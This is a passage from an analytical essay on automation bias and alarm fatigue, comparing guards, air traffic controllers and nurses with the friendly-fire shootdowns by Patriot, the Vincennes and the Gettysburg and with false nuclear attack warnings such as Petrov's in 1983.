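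Dillon and colleagues are only partly right to argue from this case that the alarms worked as designed and the problem was how people resolved them, because some of the equipment was broken. A fixed camera covering where the activists got in had been out of order for about six months. The inspectors also found that another piece of equipment had a broken feature that, if working, would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone. Nobody told officers starting a shift what was broken, and they often found out only when they tried to use it.

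The broken equipment made each false alarm slower to check. When a camera failed, an officer usually had to go and rule out something that a working camera could have ruled out in seconds. A senior security official told the inspectors that sending officers too often in place of cameras, together with the false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. That is plausible, but a single break-in provides no comparison with a night when the same guards had heard fewer false alarms.

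Earlier tests had missed the problem. A May 2012 assessment found that Y-12's systems were highly likely to detect intruders, but it examined only the alarm system, not whether guards would believe an alert.

### Why controllers and nurses differ

The predictive value of the alerts explains some of the difference. Over half of the conflict alerts that Wickens and colleagues studied were true, while one alarm in a hundred needed action on the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed. But the Philadelphia nurses apparently sorted good alarms from bad even though only about one in 235 was good, so something else must matter too.

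Controllers can see both aircraft on the radar display before the alert, and have often already made their own judgement by the time it comes. Wickens and colleagues found support for this within their own data. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system to warn them but complied less with its warnings. This comparison is more convincing than one between controllers and nurses because the job and the alert software were the same.

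A nurse in the patient's room has the same advantage and can check with a glance. In the hospital where Bonafide and colleagues filmed, a nurse elsewhere received a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor". A Patriot crew looking at a missile symbol is in a position more like that nurse's than a controller's. McLoone, McNamara and Jennings (2023), in *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*, staged low-oxygen alarms on working children's wards and identified a direct view, a second notification and teamwork as among the things that helped staff respond.

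The effort a check requires also matters. A controller needs only a few seconds, whereas a nurse may have to leave another patient. Nurses in Philadelphia responded faster when they had only one patient, which resembles the finding by Manzey and colleagues that students stopped checking unreliable alarms when they had an extra task. But an easy check does not ensure that people will make it, since the officer at Y-12 only had to look through a window and did not.

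That officer had no reason to expect anything there. Controllers regularly get true alerts, and within minutes they see whether the two aircraft would have passed safely. Nurses find out whether an alarm was real when they reach the patient. A guard who silences an alarm without looking learns nothing from it, and if no intruder has ever come, every dismissal seems to have been correct. After months of this, the guard may feel confident with no evidence of being able to recognise a real break-in.

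The people who could prevent errors also do not always suffer the consequences. A controller who makes an operational error is likely to face the consequences. At Y-12, by contrast, one contractor maintained the alarms and cameras while another employed the guards. The first contractor could have reduced the false alarms but did not have to answer them, and its maintenance staff delayed repairs while they installed new equipment. In hospitals, the patient suffers most from a missed alarm, but a nurse who runs to every harmless alarm takes time from other patients who may need it more.

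These explanations are reasonable, but the three workplaces differ in too many ways to tell from observation how much each explanation contributes. Researchers would have to change one condition at a time, for example by sending a randomly chosen group of nurses text messages that include the patient's readings.

### Failures that leave no record

Even a large sample can miss rare, serious failures. Allendoerfer and colleagues checked 1,573 conflict alerts against the FAA's database and found no operational errors. If one alert in 525 led to an error, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time. At that rate, the 36,705 conflict alerts the FAA facilities supplied, mostly from about a week of traffic, would have led to about 70 errors. The true number is probably far lower, but the sample cannot rule out 70, and the incidents that prompted the study show that such failures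 happen. Nuclear warning centres are an extreme case, because their records contain many alerts but no real nuclear attack that a crew could have answered late.

Other failures never enter the data because someone has switched the alert off. Dillon and colleagues recount that the gas alarm on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had been in "inhibited" mode for a year so that false alarms would not wake the crew. A study of response times on the rig would have found no slow responses to that alarm. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of hospital research, reports that more than half of nurses silenced or disabled alarms.

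Some failures become known only because they do harm. In January 2010 a heart patient at Massachusetts General Hospital died after the patient's heart slowed and then stopped over about 20 minutes. None of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps at the nurses' station or seeing the messages on three hallway signs. If the patient had recovered unaided, there might have been no investigation. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal, according to Zhu and colleagues (2025). Missed alarms that do little harm are surely more common than those that kill, so most of them probably went unreported.

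## Investigations of aircraft shot down by mistake

When a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, an official inquiry usually follows. Investigators can replay radar recordings, work out what each screen displayed and question the people watching it. They learn far more about one error than they could from an experiment, but they rarely examine cases in which a crew saw similar evidence and held its fire.

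The automated system played a different role in each case below. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after their computers reported missiles that did not exist. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although its radar data were largely correct. In 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 when its screens lacked the information that would have identified the jet as friendly.

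### The Patriot losses of 2003

The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a false missile symbol, got no IFF reply and had about a minute to decide. Later in the same war, a US Navy F/A-18 was shot down in different circumstances, partly because of a precaution that commanders had introduced after the Tornado loss.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, studied both shootdowns at the Army's request and described the sequence of events in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

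Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the headquarters above the batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, found no missile, and homed in on the F/A-18. The pilot died.

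The standby rule did require a human decision before the launch, but it failed because the person making that decision thought they were deciding something else.

In another account, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007) wrote this in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army had fitted the system to its soldiers, and the Defense Science Board describes the event in much the same way. The difference matters for prevention. If the radar was tracking the jet under a wrong label, a working IFF exchange might have corrected it. But even a perfect IFF system would have received no reply from a track with nothing behind it, just as it would have received none from a real missile. The later account is probably the better one because it is more specific and explains how the interceptor found the jet, but the detailed findings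 remain classified.

IFF failed badly elsewhere in the war. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier training exercises, and was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Crews trained to discount a missing reply would therefore have had good reason to do so. They also had little chance of checking an identification with other units, because Patriot's links to them were weak.

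The crews most needed to know that Patriot could confuse aircraft with missiles. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that the software misclassified tracks, but software upgrades did not fully correct the problem and the test results did not reach training or operating procedures. Crews could go on believing that the system would not make such a mistake. Hawley writes that the Patriot branch's culture stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

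The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of rote drills instead of practice in judgement. Soldiers rehearsed how to respond to a missile symbol, but not what to do when the symbol was wrong. Crews could carry out the procedures quickly and so thought they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the batteries and at the battalion headquarters that supervised them.

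This trust had built up over many years. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic missile system designed to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley argues that such automation made sense for Safeguard but not for Patriot, which works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are harder to classify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews had to use it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because a person cannot work through each step of a ballistic missile engagement in time. After the war, the Army was confident in the mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

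Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the 2003 war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were friendly fire. That share is high for a weapon, but it depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 and the same two mistakes had occurred, the share would have been about 2%. Friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the two losses amount to about one in 20,000. Two mistakes in only 11 engagements are also consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2% to about 50% of engagements.

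The same automation, training and habits of trust also produced the nine correct engagements. The Defense Science Board judged eight of them successes and the ninth a probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Up to 40 American and 22 allied batteries took part. Trusting the software was therefore a defensible policy against ballistic missiles, but it became dangerous when there were so few missiles among so many friendly flights.

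In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### The airliner that the Vincennes took for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Airbus was carrying about 290 people to Dubai. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit it, killing everyone on board.

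The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes recorded the position, height and IFF replies of every track, along with the buttons that operators pressed. This allowed Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), to compare what the crew reported with what their consoles had shown. The times below are approximate.

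| Minutes after take-off | Aircraft's distance and height | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 nautical miles away, climbing | Began tracking it |
| 3 | Still approaching and climbing | Reported an F-14 fighter |
| 4 | 28 miles | Told headquarters they intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 5 | 20 miles, passing 10,000 feet | Held fire on the captain's decision |
| 6 | 15 to 16 miles, still climbing | Gave reports of a descent, after which the captain decided to fire |
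| 7 | 8 miles, at 13,500 feet | Hit it with two missiles |

The F-14 label came from an IFF reply that probably belonged to another aircraft. The airliner was transmitting in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. An operator interrogated the new track from a separate IFF console, which accepted replies only from a chosen distance. The operator set the distance to cover the area around the airfield, and the setting did not change as the airliner flew away. At least once, the console picked up a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

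The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives this explanation as fact, but the officers who reviewed the inquiry considered it plausible and could not verify it. Aegis never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. The signal appeared briefly on one console, and the crew used it to identify the track for the rest of the flight.

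The crew had several chances to correct the F-14 label. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the F-14 report. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which was listed for that day and had left 27 minutes late. The Naval History and Heritage Command blames the late departure, the dark room, and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai. The aircraft was inside a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide, three or four miles from its centre. The captain thought that airliners normally kept close to the centre line, so he found its position suspicious.

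Radio challenges did not show whether the aircraft was hostile either. The inquiry counted five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international one, and the airliner answered none of them. An attacker would have stayed silent, but so would an airline crew who were not listening to those frequencies. The challenges could also endanger airliners. Less than a month earlier, another American warship, USS Halyburton, had told a British Airways flight to turn, and the flight obeyed and came close to hitting another airliner.

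The tactical information coordinator, who helped to track aircraft, then announced repeatedly over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although the coordinator's own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the same data on a readout in front of him but passed the reports on without checking it. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show an aircraft's height in real time.

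Three other people on watch also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the reviewers could not establish that any of them had concluded this independently. All three were in the same room, exposed to the F-14 report and an increasingly agitated colleague. A medical team that joined the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced that an attack is under way reject or misread data that do not fit. Nobody can test this explanation after the event, but it resembles the simulated engine fire, in which pilots remembered confirming indicators that had never appeared.

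The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have determined the captain's decision to fire. They began only 20 to 30 seconds before that decision, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have treated it the same way. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

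The captain's earlier restraint gives Crist's view some support. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he refused his adviser's request to fire because he lacked electronic evidence of an attack, and he still lacked it when he fired. But by then the aircraft had also halved its distance from the ship, so he might have fired even without a report that it was descending. The captain testified that the altitude was only one piece of information among many, though he could hardly know what he would have done without it.

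After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, new rules stressed that American captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, intelligence reports had warned of an unusual attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. American officers had also received reports that Iran was trying to adapt F-14s to attack ships, though the intelligence given to the Vincennes mentioned no known case of an F-14 bombing a ship. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown. The crew had some reason to fear an attack, but they seem to have given the warnings much more weight than the ordinary traffic.

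The recordings confirm that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the system did not identify it as civilian. Later writers sometimes credit Aegis with doing both. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, for example, describes the system as having correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that its sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. The Mode III reply was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that it was one. The crew also entered the track into the system as an F-14, so anyone who glanced at the label afterwards was reading a colleague's mistaken conclusion rather than a sensor measurement.

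Trusting the machine more would therefore have corrected the crew's altitude error but not the misidentification. To correct that, someone had to read the timetable properly or notice that the military reply had never come back.

### USS Gettysburg and the missing friendly labels

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), jets from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman were returning to their ship in the Red Sea. The cruiser Gettysburg, which was responsible for the carrier group's air defence, fired a missile at one jet and then another at a second. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed a plane length or two behind its target. The cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it, Air Force Times reports.

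The Gettysburg's crew were right to expect missiles that night. The Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had been attacking ships in the area, responded quickly to American strikes, and the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. An unknown track was far more likely to be a missile here than over Iraq in 2003. But the crew underestimated the chance that a track was friendly, because they believed that no friendly aircraft were still in the air.

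Several systems that might have corrected this belief were working badly. The Link 16 data link had been unreliable for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening. It was working again about two hours before the shots, but the investigators still counted its faults among the causes. According to TWZ, watchstanders told them that the IFF system sometimes displayed outdated information, failed to show replies in the encrypted Mode 5, or did not match replies to tracks from the network that combines different ships' radar data. A friendly aircraft could therefore reply correctly and still not appear as friendly on the cruiser's screens.

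The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) also reports that the Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed on it, and that the radar of an airborne early warning aircraft had a fault. The watch in the combat information centre was changing over as the jets came back. According to The Washington Times (2025), the incoming team did not know about the IFF fault.

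The Gettysburg's crew knew too little about the plan to make up for these faults. They had not helped to plan the strikes, and members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise with the group to two days. During the evening, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors about it.

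Aegis showed the jets as unknown, not as missiles, and people judged them to be missiles based on what they expected to see. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is an unusual kind of automation bias, because nobody followed a wrong instruction. The crew apparently assumed that a working system would have identified a friendly track as friendly.

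At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had taken for an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigators concluded that people across the strike group had the information and the time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Those people did not challenge the mistake firmly enough, which the Navy calls a lack of "forceful backup".

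The battle watch captain, one of the officers on duty, gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. The delay shows how confused the group was, but it probably did not cause the second shot. Both missiles left the ship between 11:25 and 11:26, so only an order within seconds could have prevented the second launch. A slower order might still have protected the third jet if the crew had decided to fire at it. According to TWZ, others did call to cease fire, but the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear them. The investigators also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

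Official statements differ on how much to blame the equipment. The investigators listed the condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that made the captain's decision wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions neither system and attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup and poor cohesion. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, but describes the faults later in the same article. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

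The equipment was clearly part of the cause, but it was not enough to cause the shootdown by itself. More than 30 American warships had taken part in sustained combat over the previous two years, and the IFF problem was not confined to the Gettysburg, yet most of these ships seem to have avoided shooting down their own aircraft. The Gettysburg's watch team did not know about the fault, did not understand the plan, and had seldom worked with their colleagues. Bad luck may also have played a part.

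### A fighter pilot's mistake over Kuwait

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 is weak evidence about automated warning. A Kuwaiti F/A-18, not a ground battery, reportedly shot them down, and a fighter pilot does not depend on a computer's classification the way a Patriot crew does. The case would be relevant to automation only if an official inquiry found that the pilot had acted on a false track or label from another system.

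### What an inquiry can prove

Inquiries are most reliable about what happened and in what order, provided that a machine was recording. Without the Vincennes's tapes, Fogarty would have had several witnesses who remembered a descending aircraft, and a report from the ship that agreed with them. The first public account relied on this kind of evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe said the airliner had been diving outside its normal corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. The inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

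Recordings cannot show what a person was thinking, and hindsight can distort how investigators judge a decision. After the F/A-18's loss in 2003, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight and, the board thought, had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crew had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Someone who knows that the track was false can easily pick out the signs, but the director had only seconds to do so, and aborting the shot against a real missile could have led to deaths.

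A milder version of the same criticism applies to Hawley's own study. The general who requested it wanted to know how the Patriot branch had reached a point where such incidents were "almost inevitable". That question makes it easy to see every earlier decision as a step towards the shootdown. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched training, but had no comparison with an army that had trained its crews differently.

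Evidence from before an accident avoids some of this difficulty. The training exercises that exposed the weakness of IFF and the tests in which Patriot misclassified tracks both took place before anyone knew how the war would go. Hawley had also written a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers of automation in air defence. A member of the Army's investigating team later said it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. But people tend to remember the warnings that came true, and a general warning about automation cannot establish what caused a particular loss.

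Whether investigators fault a crew also depends on the standard they choose. Crowe judged the captain of the Vincennes by what the captain believed, and concluded that firing was the only prudent course. The Gettysburg's investigators judged its captain against the "totality of information available" to him, and found the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Both captains had acted on false information from their own teams. By the standard applied to the Gettysburg, the decision to fire on Flight 655 also looks wrong, because the correct altitude was on consoles a few feet from the captain.

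Commands often investigate themselves, which gives them reasons to prefer some explanations. Fogarty was on the staff of Central Command, whose subordinate headquarters had agreed to the Vincennes's plan to engage, and Crist was his superior. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran. The inquiry's opinions about blame therefore deserve less weight than its timeline, although this does not make its findings false, and it did publish facts that embarrassed the Navy. In the Gettysburg case, by contrast, the fleet commander who approved the report wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and inexperience.

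Much of the evidence is also secret. The full Defense Science Board report and the Army's inquiries into the Patriot losses are classified, and the public copy of the Vincennes report omits most of the rules of engagement. The Navy released 152 pages on the Gettysburg, but Breaking Defense describes them as the most heavily redacted of the Navy's four reports on the Truman's deployment. According to The Washington Times, the investigators wrote that the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. An outsider can't judge whether that is fair without knowing what each data point was, who could see it and how many others suggested the jets were hostile.

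Even a complete and unredacted inquiry would not show how often crews decided correctly. Suppose Patriot computers produced only two false missile tracks during the 2003 war and crews let both lead to a launch. Human judgement would then have caught none of the errors. If the computers had produced 200 false tracks and crews had stopped all but two, human judgement would have caught 99% of them. The inquiries would look much the same in both cases, because they start from the two aircraft that were lost.

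Near misses could fill part of this gap, but they attract less attention. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired on an American MQ-9 drone by mistake and failed to bring it down. Cases in which a crew nearly fired are recorded in even less detail. The day before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening, and the chairman's review covers the episode in one sentence. The third jet that the Gettysburg targeted might be the most useful case. If someone on the cruiser recognised it as friendly, investigators could learn which piece of evidence finally worked, though they could infer nothing about the crew's judgement from the jet's survival if the crew merely ran out of time to fire.

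## The record of false nuclear warnings

Nobody launched a weapon after any of the known false nuclear warnings, whereas in mistaken shootdowns a crew fired. The American evidence includes two official reports and many declassified memos. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the Soviet and Russian evidence comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

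### How often American officers had to decide

In June 1980, after two false alarms in a week, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of emergency telephone conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers compare data at four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference brings in the president.

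| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Officers considered a possible threat to North America about every five days in 1979, and more than twice a week in early 1980. Hart and Goldwater attribute the many detections to the sensitivity of the infrared satellites, which also pick up heat sources other than missiles in the atmosphere and on the ground. None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, so the predictive value was zero, as it must be for any detector in a period without attacks.

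The counts leave out alarms that computers or communications equipment generated by themselves. NORAD spokesmen thought these occurred two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

### The moon, a falling rocket and a real missile

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9%. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, explains that the radar had detected the moon rising over the horizon where Soviet missiles would appear. The radar's designers had not thought of the moon, so the 99.9% figure could not have allowed for it.

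In some accounts, the officers in charge calmly checked the system and recognised the mistake, while in others they were closer to panic. An attack that day would have been strange because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. Scientists found a reliable fix within weeks.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences also began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, at four in the morning. Odom later called the experience "chilling" and recalled wondering how to use the four or five minutes left, according to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) from the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects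 declassified documents.

In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands for training. The next day, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported the launches and a possible landing area for one missile that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The missiles were real and the sensors had worked, but the early part of the flight was not enough to show where that missile was going.

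### Test data on live screens

On 13 January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to demonstrate the system to a visiting Communist Party official, without telling any higher headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. An intermediate headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. Podvig adds that in March 1979 a Soviet computer treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real one. Neither alarm set off the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

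On 9 November 1979, a simulated mass attack appeared on the warning screens at NORAD and the other American command posts. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards an account of the incident that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed that it did not match the attack on their screens. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's screen showed more than 200.

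Brown wrote that the officers ruled out an attack in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes, counted from when the test data first appeared. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown also wrote that no nuclear forces increased their readiness, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts but also a reason to reassure the president.

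*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. This corrects newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

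NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was refused for lack of money. After the false alarm, it got a separate $16 million test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Test data was mistaken for real data twice more in March 1980, before the separate centre opened, although Brown had assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and how the next day an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and set a switch wrongly. Officers recognised both errors quickly. Before the second test, they had given everyone who would see the data 72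 hours' notice and set up a voice link between them. This did not prevent the error, but the people watching already knew of a likely innocent explanation.

### A 46-cent chip

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes a false alarm on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the number soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first alarm, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's screen showed no missiles.

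Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The first reason was the strongest because satellites and some of the radars sent data directly to all four command posts, so a fault in NORAD's messages could not affect those readings. A second source helps only if it does not share the cause of the error, so the separate communication lines mattered as much as the separate sensors.

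The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, the conference led Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for flight. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

The cause was a failed chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, in a device that prepared NORAD's messages. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. The fault could look like an attack only because the designers had used a warning message to test the lines.

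On 6 June, NORAD ran the system the same way to find the fault and produced another false warning of an attack. A software change meant to catch the error did not stop the warning, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO counts the incident as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, and Brown's memo both place it below that level.

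National security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski nearly woke President Carter over one of these alarms. According to Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later became Defense Secretary, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to strike back. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

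The National Security Archive's 2012 article dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. June is more likely, because the alarm on 3 June began in the middle of the night and the chip was producing twos and zeros, the digits in 2,200. If so, officers at the command posts doubted the alarm almost from the start, but the missile count reached the White House before their doubts did.

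NORAD changed the format of its line-check messages and installed a screen showing what it was sending to others. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explains why SAC had previously reacted to any warning, however unlikely. Its bombers no longer waited in the air with nuclear weapons as they had in the 1950s and 1960s, so they needed time to get off the ground. Starting the engines was easy to reverse, which justified a low threshold for doing so, while the extra check would delay the response to a real attack.

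Soviet observers might have seen those preparations as threatening. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether American precautions could set off a Soviet alarm, an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. After the November 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Officers had handled a false attack warning well, though with some confusion, and Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a true one. In 1985, GAO found that "the false events have not stopped".

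### Stanislav Petrov's decision

In 1983, Soviet leaders had reasons to take a warning seriously. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in the KGB, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that autumn. Chatham House, a British policy institute, calls the period a low point in superpower relations.

On the night of 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the centre south-west of Moscow that controlled the Soviet early-warning satellites. The system had entered service nine months earlier. Its software reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. Together, these reports triggered a "missile attack" warning, which went automatically to the next headquarters and apparently on to the General Staff.

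The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They also checked the satellite's live picture, which should have shown a launch, and saw none. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He later explained that an attack without any build-up was unlikely, that the United States would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and that the system, whose reliability was still in question, was known to give false alarms.

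Not all of the evidence pointed the same way, and some of it was weaker than it looked.

| What Petrov knew | Points towards | How much it should have counted |
|---|---|---|
| The computer reported a launch | Attack | Moderately, because the system was new and had been wrong before |
| It then reported several more | Attack | Little extra, because one software error could produce them all |
| The crew found no malfunction | Attack | Little, because working software can misread what it sees |
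| Relations with the United States were very tense | Attack | Somewhat, by raising the base rate |
| No fighting or immediate crisis had led up to it | False alarm | Considerably, by lowering the base rate |
| There were only a few missiles | False alarm | Considerably, because a first strike would need far more |
| The crew saw no launch in the picture | False alarm | Considerably, but the picture came from the same satellite |

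The number of missiles did not settle whether the alarm was false, because Soviet planners feared a strike on their leaders, which might need only a few missiles. However, missiles launched from American soil would take about half an hour to arrive, so they would be a poor choice for a surprise strike.

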